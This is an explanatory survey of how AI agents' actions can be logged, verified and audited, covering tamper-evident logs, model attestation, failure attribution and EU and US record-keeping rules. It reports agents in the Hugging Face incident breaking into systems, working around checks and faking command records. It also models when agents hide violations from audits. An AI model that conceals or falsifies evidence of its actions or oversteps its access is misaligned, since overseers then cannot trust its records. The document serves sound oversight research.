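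Some designs use a blockchain to check an agent's actions before it takes them. Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025), in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, had smart contracts check every proposed action on a permissioned blockchain, which only approved computers can join. This raised the average decision time from 1.42 to 1.82 seconds and cut throughput by about 18%. The contracts blocked 14 unsafe actions in simulated traffic, healthcare and inventory systems. The system without a blockchain blocked none, but it had no safety check, and an ordinary program applying the same rules could presumably have blocked the same 14. The blockchain itself adds a shared record, but a company that runs all the approved computers may be able to rewrite it.

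A receipt from the service that carried out the action can reveal an event missing from the log, which none of these options can do. Suppose the payment company signs a statement for every refund, with the amount, the recipient, the time and the shop's request number. If the company has receipts for two $60 refunds and the shop's log shows only one, the log is incomplete. The receipt also helps establish whether the log's entries are true, because the payment company knows whether the money moved, while the harness has only what the payment tool returned.

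The auditor should get the receipts from the payment company, since a shop that hides a log entry can hide the matching receipt too. If the receipts were numbered consecutively, the auditor could also spot a missing one. Ethereum already numbers the transactions from each account this way.

Receipts cover only actions that reach another organisation. Nobody has a reason to issue one when an agent reads a file, ignores a policy or decides not to pay. The receiving service may also make mistakes or have an interest in the dispute. For payments, though, an auditor's time is probably better spent comparing the log with the payment company's records than checking where the shop anchored its hashes.

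### Proving which model produced an output

The simplest evidence of origin is a signed statement from the vendor that a particular model produced the output. A customer who suspects the vendor of substituting a cheaper model needs stronger evidence.

**Trusted hardware.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's administrator should not be able to read or change. The chip signs a hash of the loaded program, a step called attestation, and an outsider compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. If the program also checks the hash of the model's weights, the signature ties an output to that model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini that used attestation. The parties approved the code before the encrypted test questions and the model's weights entered Google's enclave,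 and only the auditor, AVERI, could decrypt and grade the results of its run. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. The method therefore works for a large commercial model, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker who extracted the chip's signing key could forge attestations.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a vendor prove mathematically that a model with certain weights turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. The vendor first publishes a hash or similar commitment to the weights, so that it can't switch models later. A checker then doesn't have to trust the vendor or its hardware. According to Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, proving a single pass of text through a full language model takes minutes to hours even with special hardware, which limits the method to small models.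 They are promoting a competing system, and the work they cite is from 2017 and 2022, so proving may have become faster since.

**Re-execution by verifiers.** EigenAI has other computers run the model again and compare the results. This requires exactly repeatable output, so EigenAI uses batch-invariant kernels, a fixed seed and identical software. The operator, which is the company running the model, puts down a deposit. For each answer, it signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can challenge the answer for a limited time. If someone does, a group of verifiers decrypts the request inside enclaves, runs the model and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. The operator loses its deposit unless at least two-thirds of the votes confirm the match.

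Alves and colleagues describe the operator's incentive with a short formula, where p is the chance of a challenge, G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit:

expected gain = (1 − p) × G − p × S

If a cheater stands to gain $1,000 but could lose a $99,000 deposit, cheating loses money on average once more than 1% of answers are challenged. Most answers therefore don't need to be rerun.

In 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, every output matched. No outputs matched between an H100 and the older A100, so verifiers need the same type of chip as the operator. They also need the model's weights, so a vendor with a secret model would have to allow its weights into the verifiers' enclaves. The deterministic software added about 1.8% to the response time, but the paper doesn't state the model's size, so that figure is hard to apply to a frontier system.

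| Method | Reported cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | No figure for the Gemini audit | Large commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes to hours per pass, according to Alves and colleagues | Small models |
| Re-execution | 1.8% longer response time, plus a full rerun by each verifier in a dispute | Not stated |

EigenAI suits quick disputes better than audits that start months later. Its challenge period is short by design, and the system does not release decryption keys after retiring them, so a late investigator may have a valid receipt for a request that nobody can decrypt.

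Even a perfect proof of origin shows only that a certain model produced a certain output from a certain input. The proof is still valid if the model requested a payment because of a hidden instruction in a customer's ticket, if the order record was wrong, or if the harness left out the refund policy. It also covers only the model's text, so it would not reveal that the harness paid $600 when the model had asked for $60. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of calls to outside services, which would help with this last problem.

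A company could also run the model with ten different seeds and keep only the answer it liked best. That answer would pass every check because the model did produce it. An investigator would need a record of the other nine runs to detect the selection, so this is also a problem of completeness.

### When an agent can hide the evidence

EigenAI's formula assumes that a check always exposes cheating, because the operator has already published the evidence. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study what happens when an agent can hide or alter the evidence. They start from a standard idea in the economics of crime, that people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is heavy enough. Penalties for people are limited because people can't pay more than they own and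 can refuse a job with ruinous penalties. An AI developer can set the penalty as high as it likes because it writes the agent's training objective.

Gans and Holden find that stronger auditing causes the violations it doesn't deter to be better hidden. To illustrate with an invented example much simpler than their model, suppose an agent can gain 15 points by breaking a rule and can erase all the evidence by giving up 2 points.

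| Conditions | Obey | Break the rule openly | Break it and erase the evidence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of an audit, penalty of 100 | 0 | 14 | 13 | Break it openly |
| 10% chance of an audit, penalty of 100 | 0 | 5 | 13 | Hide it |
| 1% chance of an audit, penalty of 10,000 | 0 | −85 | 13 | Hide it |
| The same, but erasing fails | 0 | −85 | −87 | Obey |
| 1% chance, penalty of 10,000, erasing works, 14 points for stopping | 14 | −85 | 13 | Obey |

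More frequent audits deter some violations. An agent with only 1.5 points to gain would break the rule openly at a 1% audit rate and obey at 10%. But the agent with 15 points to gain starts hiding its violations, so the company finds fewer of them and may wrongly conclude that the agent has improved. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because an agent that has erased the evidence is never penalized.

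In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and the agent cannot learn in advance what the developer will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder or reduce the ways to do it. Giving credit for stopping fits Anthropic's finding that its research model gave up an impossible task when it could do so without penalty.

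Gans and Holden's real example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit the answers they found. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had done so and kept attacking other systems to find a way around it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Gans and Holden cite, some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions other than the ones they had taken. Hashing such a record would only have preserved the false entries.

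Gans and Holden's result assumes that agents understand the audits and respond to expected rewards. Nordqvist (2026) stresses in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the result is a theoretical prediction and that Gans and Holden didn't measure how often deployed agents behave this way. The Hugging Face agents fit the assumption quite well. Mythos 5 fits it less well, since it became more likely to break a rule simply because a few turns had passed since the reminder. A developer also can't be sure that a penalty in training will have the same weight in the agent's later decisions.

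*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of the same incident. An audit that agents believe in is safe if they cannot access the record. If they can access it, the audit is safe only if they are certain enough that they will be caught. The model does not include learning, but the paper notes that real agents who watched others attack for days without consequences would come to expect less detection. Occasional audits would then have to catch someone visibly to keep deterring attacks.

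For both models, the record must be out of the agent's reach, which anchoring alone does not ensure. If an agent deletes an anchored log, the hash stays on the blockchain, but there is no log to compare it with. The harness therefore has to send each entry to a computer the agent cannot access, preferably before the action runs. The developer could also treat a missing log as a violation in itself, so that an agent gains nothing by deleting one.

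## Deciding whether a rule was broken and who was responsible

Once a log is stored out of the agent's reach, an auditor still has to compare it with a rule and work out who was responsible for any violation. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, sets out what a record must contain for an auditor to do this.

### The five parts of a verdict

They write the verdict of an audit as a list of five items:

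V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the protection against changes to the record. Each item requires a condition. The examples below come from the shop's second agent, the one that pays suppliers.

| Part of the verdict | What the record must allow | A record that fails |
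|---|---|---|
| Action | Reconstructing each relevant action | The log shows that the payment tool ran, but not the amount or the payee. |
| Context | Identifying phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs | The log contains a payment but not the blocked attempt before it. |
| Compliance | Checking the rule mechanically | The rule requires an approval, and the log has no field for approvals. |
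| Responsibility | Tracing the action back to whoever started it | The log names a sub-agent but not the agent that gave it the task. |
| Integrity | Detecting later changes | The log is a database table that an administrator can edit. |

Nian and colleagues illustrate context with an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the email and gets human approval for the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell this run from one that went smoothly, or from one in which the agent reworded the email to get around the check.

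The paper also defines measures for each condition. For actions, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is the share of necessary fields that are kept for each action. A log that lists every payment without amounts or payees scores perfectly on the first and close to zero on the second. A run counts as auditable if it meets a set of thresholds, but the paper gives no guidance on how high they should be, so a company could pass by setting them low.

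### Are five conditions the right number?

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the other four hold. They also argue that no sixth is needed, though they acknowledge that they have no formal proof of this. For example, they count speed of detection as part of compliance, and they treat privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence.

The claim of necessity is true mainly because of how the paper defines a verdict. An auditor who only wants to know whether a payment broke a rule doesn't need to know who was responsible. Checking a flat ban on payments above $5,000 requires the amount but not the approvals or retries. Other evidence can sometimes replace even integrity. If the payment company's own records confirm an entry in an unprotected log, an auditor can reasonably rely on that entry, although the paper's integrity scale would give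 the log the lowest grade.

The claim that no sixth condition is needed is harder to defend, because none of the five requires the entries to be true. The measures depend only on whether fields are present, so a log can still score perfectly if a bug makes the harness record "approved by manager" for every payment. One could read "reconstructing an action" as reconstructing it correctly, but the paper's formulas don't include that requirement.

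The verdict also leaves out the agent's reasons. These matter for a rule such as "open a customer's file only to handle that customer's request", because the same lookup may comply or not depending on its purpose. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to what they call structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields without knowing the agent's reasons. They leave rules that depend on meaning as an open problem.

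### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

In this framework, checking a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell, which Nian and colleagues call undecidable. They state that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that is missing from every step that could have supplied it, no matter how many events the log contains.

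The proof takes only a few lines, because a decidable rule is by definition one whose required fields are all in the record. The proposition is still useful, since a company can compare its rules with its log format before it deploys an agent and find the rules it will never be able to check.

Suppose the shop requires prior approval for payments over $1,000. The table shows what an auditor could conclude about each of four payments using three versions of the log. In the third version, the approvals come from a separate system whose clock may be up to 15 minutes off.

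| Payment | No approval field | Approval field and reliable times | Approval field and unreliable times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400, no approval | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| $1,500, approved at 10:02 and paid at 10:05 | Undecidable | Complied | Undecidable |
| $2,200, paid at 14:10 and approved at 14:20 | Undecidable | Violated | Undecidable |
| $5,000, approved the day before payment | Undecidable | Complied | Complied |

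Without an approval field, a million more entries about prices, prompts and tool results would not show whether the three larger payments complied. The $400 payment complies anyway, because the rule doesn't apply to it. The proposition is a little too strong if read literally, since it would make the whole rule undecidable even in a month when every payment was small.

An approval field isn't enough if the order of events is uncertain, as in the third version. The uncertainty only matters when the gap between events is shorter than the possible clock error, so the $5,000 payment is still easy to judge. The shop could avoid the problem by including a hash of the manager's signed approval in each payment entry. Nobody can calculate that hash before the approval exists, so its presence in the entry proves, without a clock, that the approval came first.

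An empty approval field can also be ambiguous. A blank field on a $1,800 payment shows that the agent broke the rule only if the harness records every approval. If managers sometimes approve payments by phone, the payment may have been approved without being recorded.

A program that ignores the undecidable outcome can produce many false accusations, as happened when Kekatos and colleagues ran their checker on existing agent logs. None of the 6,899 runs they took from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, contained an explicit approval, so the checker treated every risky action as unapproved. In banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. It should have marked all these flagged runs as undecidable.

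Better logging would not have fixed this, because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, and the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The rules of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, tell the agent to ask before it changes anything, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 runs. A company that wants to check for approvals therefore has to make the agent stop and ask, as well as add a field to the log. Kekatos and colleagues also recommend tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, because otherwise an approval for one payment could seem to cover another.

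### How close current software comes

*Auditable Agents* offers three sets of evidence, all produced with its authors' own tools. For the first, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, for risky patterns without running it. The program reported 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

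These warnings are unconfirmed, and only 134 of the 617 were in the highest confidence tier. When the group scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false positives. That rate may not apply to the six projects, because many of the OpenClaw warnings concerned powers that its developers deliberately give to extensions.

The scan also provides little information about audits, since a project could check every input and log nothing, or the reverse. Nian and colleagues call the findings indirect evidence and argue that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. This is plausible, but the scan didn't test it.

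The evidence that protected logging is practical is better. Aegis, the group's program for checking and recording tool calls, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls per run would trigger two or three false alarms, which would probably bother users more than the delay.

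Aegis's records identify the component that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a deployed system for all five conditions.

### Following the chain of responsibility

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to restock lamps. The agent tells a sub-agent to pay the supplier, the sub-agent calls a payment tool, and the tool sends a request to the payment company. An auditor who starts from the payment has to establish every link back to the employee.

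| Link | Record that establishes it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to agent | The employee's login and request | Several employees use one account. |
| Agent to sub-agent | The assigned task, with an identifier that appears in both logs | The harness logs the sub-agent's work but not the handoff. |
| Sub-agent to tool | The tool call, with the sub-agent's identity | Every agent calls the tool under the same name. |
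| Tool to payment company | A request number that appears in the shop's log and on the company's receipt | The tool doesn't save the number. |

Nian and colleagues measure how far back an auditor can follow the chain without a gap. If the harness doesn't log the handoff to the sub-agent, the auditor can identify only three of the five participants: the payment company, the tool and the sub-agent. Even if the employee's request is preserved, it doesn't count towards the measure because no record connects it to the payment. An auditor might still match the two by amount and time. That would be reasonable if only one employee had ordered lamps that day, but risky if ten had.

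Shared credentials can also obscure who made a payment. If two agents and a bookkeeper use the same key for the payment company, the company can confirm that someone used the shop's key but not who. The shop's own log might distinguish them if every request goes through the harness. But if the bookkeeper can also use the key from a laptop, a payment missing from the log could have come from the bookkeeper or from an agent's script. Separate keys would resolve this with very little effort.

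In *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, South and colleagues (2025) propose a more elaborate solution, a signed token that records which person an agent is acting for and what the agent may do. Nian and colleagues point out that such tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose that the harness include the responsible person or organisation in the record of every transfer, including each handoff to a sub-agent.

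A chain can also lead to the wrong person. Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users from a shared memory and found that material meant for one user can affect another user's task even when no one attacks the system. If the purchasing agent applies one manager's standing permission to another manager's order, the log may correctly show who placed the order even though the permission came from someone else.

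When there are no logs, an auditor may still recover part of the chain from the agents' text. Nian and colleagues tested a method that uses secret keys to slightly shift each agent's choice of words as it writes. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly.

With all the agents' identifiers removed, the method's accuracy at the level of whole agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. That is still far too low to support an accusation. The method also has to be running before the incident, and it can identify who wrote a passage but can't identify who made a payment. It would be most useful for a report that several agents wrote together and someone then copied into an email without its history.

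### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete chain, an auditor may not know where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results on the Who&When benchmark, with accuracy of only 53.5% in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the decisive step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

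Results have since improved. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. With GLM-5.2, this method found the responsible agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model read each log in one go, it scored 62.5% and 17.9%, so most of the improvement in finding the step comes from the method rather than from a newer model.

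In one example, a multi-agent system had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table that correctly included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent left the film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA traced the error to step 16, which was correct because the agent already had the right table by then.

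Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted an error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail, so the cause is known. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods for finding the cause have "nearly saturated" them. Inserted errors may well be easier to find than natural ones.

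Some natural failures also cannot be traced from the available logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that these make up at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the benchmark recorded the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They collected 220 failed runs with full inputs. With the complete record, their main method identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

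Human experts don't always agree on the answer either. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A method can therefore disagree with the official label without being wrong.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a log matter most. In its simulated workflows, one component picks the wrong record and later components process it correctly, until a final check finds the error. Five language models almost always recognised that a run had failed, even when they received only general fields compatible with OpenTelemetry's conventions. But with those fields they located the source in at most 0.5% of cases, compared with 33.8% to 97.2%, depending on the model, with full logs. Removing only the content of the original decision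 reduced every model's score to zero. On natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, the same models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, even with full logs.

They also created pairs of runs that had different sources of error but identical visible logs, and told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient if they could not identify a single source. When the logs contained little information, none of the models named a source. When the logs were detailed but still ambiguous, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and never when the prompt told it to rule out other explanations first. A company that uses a model to investigate incidents should therefore test whether the model can report that the evidence is insufficient, since a long log may make an unsupported accusation look credible.

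### Checking claims and approvals

An audit often starts from a claim, such as an agent's report that a payment it made to a supplier was approved. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that links such claims to their evidence. The program copies the records of a coding agent's session, and a language model groups them into pieces of work and draws labelled connections between them. A connection might show that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a conclusion. In the payment example, a reviewer could follow the connection from the agent's claim to the approval and open the original record.

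In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing data, and added a safeguard and a test for it. The final report mentioned only one successful test run. With LEDGER, a reviewer could see which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

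The copied records are reliable, but the connections are a model's interpretation. A missing connection may mean that the agent's claim has no support or that the model overlooked the support. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away. They demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions but didn't measure how often its connections are right or whether reviewers find more errors with it.

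The cause of a bad decision may also lie outside the run, in an earlier change to the model or its instructions. Ojewale and colleagues propose audit trails that include such changes. In one of their hypothetical examples, a hospital notices delays in following up abnormal test results several months after introducing an assistant that drafts doctors' notes. Like the bank with its mortgage chatbot, the hospital needs to know which version was active. It also needs to know how often doctors accepted drafts with few changes, and who approved the expansion from a small trial to wider use.

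If a manager allows a release despite a failed safety test, the trail should show who made the exception, why, and what it covered. Because several companies may help build one system, Ojewale and colleagues also propose shared identifiers that let an auditor follow a model from its developer to the company using it.

Nian and colleagues object that these trails cover events such as training and deployment, but not an agent's tool calls, retries or handoffs. An investigator would need both the audit trail and a log of the agent's run, linked by the exact version number. For a disputed payment, the run log would show that version 12 of the instructions was active, and the audit trail would show who had removed the approval rule that was in version 11.

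### Causal responsibility and blame

Records can help establish what caused a violation, but blame also depends on what each person or component was supposed to do. Benchmarks for finding errors already face this problem. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is the invention. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded if the checker had done its job. They reach a different answer from the same log because their definition takes the checker's duty into account.

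The $2,200 payment that the manager approved ten minutes too late had several causes. The employee asked for the order, the agent paid without waiting, the manager was slow to respond, and the developer built a payment tool that works without an approval. Changing any of these might have prevented the violation, and an investigator could test some of these changes, for example by rerunning the agent with a clearer instruction. But no test can show whether the developer should have built the tool differently, because that depends on a norm, such as a contract, a professional standard or a law.

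Moral blame usually requires more than a broken duty. It also depends on whether the manager knew that a payment was waiting and had a reasonable chance to respond. A log might show when the notification arrived, but someone still has to decide how quickly a manager ought to answer.

Shah and Kathrotia likewise separate tracing a technical failure from assigning legal or organisational responsibility. They cite *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), in which Tibebu and Shemtaga mathematically model people and agents working together. In their model, if the group's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members influence each other in a loop, no rule for dividing responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once. Audits and oversight don't remove the conflict unless they also restrict autonomy. How much this matters in practice depends on whether one accepts all four requirements.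 A company could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance that one named person answers for the agent's payments.

Such an agreement only works if someone can connect the agent to that person. He et al. (2026) describe a Chinese identity system that links each agent to a verified person or organisation. Two public agencies each hold part of the link, and an investigator needs a separate legal order for each part to identify the owner. The system can identify the owner of an agent that made an unauthorised payment, but whether the owner has to repay the money depends on the contract or a court ruling.

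## What laws, supervisors and retention rules require

A court or supervisor can examine only the records someone has kept, and for most AI agents, no law yet lists which records must be kept. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its logging rules cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply until December 2027.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and identifying faces in a crowd. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent and an agent that trades its owner's cryptocurrency are probably in neither group. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants would normally fall under Annex III.

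The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must build this in. The logs should reveal situations in which the system becomes a risk or changes substantially. They should also help the provider monitor the system after the sale and help the deployer (the organisation using it, such as an employer with an AI recruitment agent) monitor it in use.

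Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act set the retention period. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, reprints both in a guide to record-keeping. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

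The words "under their control" leave a gap for agents. If a recruitment company builds its agent on a rented model, the model's vendor may have the only readable copy of the agent's reasoning text. The vendor is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system, so neither article requires it to keep that text.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The final text from the Council of the European Union sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

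Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change constantly, so they may soon lose the exemption. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, but rewording one instruction might not, so a provider will need records of both kinds of change to show whether its system is still exempt.

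### Traceability and replay

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose and does not mention replay (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

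That list suits face recognition well. Someone the police wrongly stopped could find out which image caused the match and which officer confirmed it. There is no equivalent list for agents, so a provider might argue that tool names and times are enough. The stricter reading, that the provider must also keep the agent's inputs, seems better because a log has to help identify risks. A trace showing that a recruitment agent called its "reject" tool 400 times would not reveal that it had rejected everyone over 50. Even the stricter reading would not require the provider to make the model's output repeatable.

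Article 12 also does not require edits to be detectable. AESIA lists integrity and authenticity among the principles of good record-keeping, but its guide is not binding, and the agency plans to revise it to reflect the Omnibus.

### Trading and banking records

Financial firms have had to keep order records for decades. Under the EU's MiFID II regime, investment firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. Their transaction reports must include a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. In the US, a broker-dealer must keep a record of each customer order for three years. The record must include the order's terms, the account, the time of entry and, where feasible, the time of execution.

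Since 2023, US broker-dealers have been able to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with a time-stamped audit trail from which an examiner can recreate any changed or deleted record. Either method protects the integrity of an order record but adds no information about why the firm placed the order.

In the invented Nvidia case from the survey by Ren and colleagues, these records would show the firm's order for 1,000 shares on Day 5, including its time and account, but not the altered headline from Day 1 or the belief the agent stored because of it.

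Ren and colleagues trace the gap to three assumptions behind the rules: that a trading system's logic is written down, that its state is the book of positions the firm's staff reconcile every day, and that an approved version behaves the same way until someone deliberately changes it. An investigator can work out why an ordinary algorithm traded by combining the order record with the source code and the market data. An investigator has no such code to read for an agent, and the agent's memory may affect an order without appearing in the firm's books.

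Ren and colleagues report that US banking guidance on model risk does not apply to generative or agentic AI, which the guidance describes as new and fast-changing. The current documents, SR 26-2 and the matching OCC Bulletin 2026-13, replaced the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 in April 2026. SR 11-7 had described since 2011 how banks should control the risks of their models, including validation by staff independent of the developers.

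A bank that uses an agent must still operate safely, supervise its staff and systems, and keep the same order records, because these duties don't depend on the technology. The replacement of SR 11-7 left examiners without an agreed description of a well-documented agent, but it did not release banks from a legal duty, since SR 11-7 was guidance without the force of law. A cautious bank could still apply the model-risk methods to its agents. In Europe, according to Ren and colleagues, the markets regulator ESMA holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others, so a firm could not excuse a missing record by blaming its vendor.

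### Draft standards for logs

Technical standards may eventually settle what an adequate log contains. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), describes capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems of any kind. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final draft stage.

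A European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. According to its catalogue entry, the draft reached public enquiry in May 2026 and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first logging duties apply.

Neither draft is specific to agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an agent-specific format in which a hash chain links the records of each session. The table shows what the records would contain for the $60 lamp payment.

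| Field | Content | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session and record number | When the call happened and where it falls in the run | Mandatory |
| Agent and software version | The refund agent, version 2.1.0 | Mandatory |
| Action and outcome | A call to the payment tool, which succeeded | Mandatory |
| Arguments | A hash of the amount and recipient | Mandatory for tool calls |
| Previous record | Its number and hash | Mandatory |
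| Model | The name and version of the language model | Optional |
| Human override | Who intervened, why, and what the agent would otherwise have done | Optional |

The format has some strengths. It has a "denied" outcome for actions that a rule blocked, which PunkGo's log left out. After a crash, the agent must add a record of the gap. A sub-agent working in parallel gets its own session, and the main agent's record of the handoff must refer to that session.

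It keeps hashes instead of the content, so an investigator cannot tell from the record above whether the agent paid $60 or $600. The shop would have to store the arguments somewhere else. The mandatory fields alone would also not be enough to determine whether a rule about human approval was followed.

Sharif uses hashes to protect privacy, but hashes give little protection when the content is easy to guess. A refund between one cent and $1,000 has only 100,000 possible amounts. If the amount is the only unknown argument, a laptop can hash them all in under a second and find the match. An auditor could recover a lost amount the same way.

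*Agent Audit Trail* is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. The March 2026 version expired on 29 September. It also gives the old August 2026 date for the AI Act and wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards. That requirement was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the adopted article.

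### Duties and incentives to delete

The refund agent's log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop may keep such data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and customers can ask it to erase them. The shop can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs them for a legal claim. Once the AI Act's six-month retention duty applies, providers of high-risk systems will be able to cite it as a reason to keep logs. The shop has no such duty, so it needs another reason to keep the data, such as a likely dispute over the refund.

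The shop could delete the ticket early and keep the payment amount, policy version and approval for longer. An auditor could still check whether the payment followed the rules. But if the ticket contained a planted instruction, deleting it would remove the evidence of why the agent paid.

Model vendors delete customers' data too. In 2025, OpenAI kept the inputs and outputs of its developer interface in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers could get a zero-retention arrangement that excluded their content from those logs. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this arrangement, but it leaves the vendor with nothing to compare with the customer's log after a dispute, so an investigator has to rely on the copy held by the party under investigation. A vendor could reduce this problem by signing a hash of each exchange and giving it to the customer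 before deleting the text.

A court can override these settings. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to erase. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero retention, since it had no data of theirs to preserve.

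The periods differ widely, as the table shows.

| Record | How long it normally lasts |
|---|---|
| Model exchanges under a zero-retention contract | The vendor does not store them after answering |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs in 2025 | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Code's transcripts on a user's computer | 30 days, unless the user changes the setting |
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | At least six months |
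| US broker-dealers' order records | At least three years |
| EU investment firms' order records | At least five years |

A company that uses Claude Code as part of a high-risk system would therefore have to change the tool's default setting. It would also have to resist the temptation, which any company faces, to delete detailed logs because they could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that deletes everything on the first permitted day may be protecting its customers' privacy, its own position in court or both.

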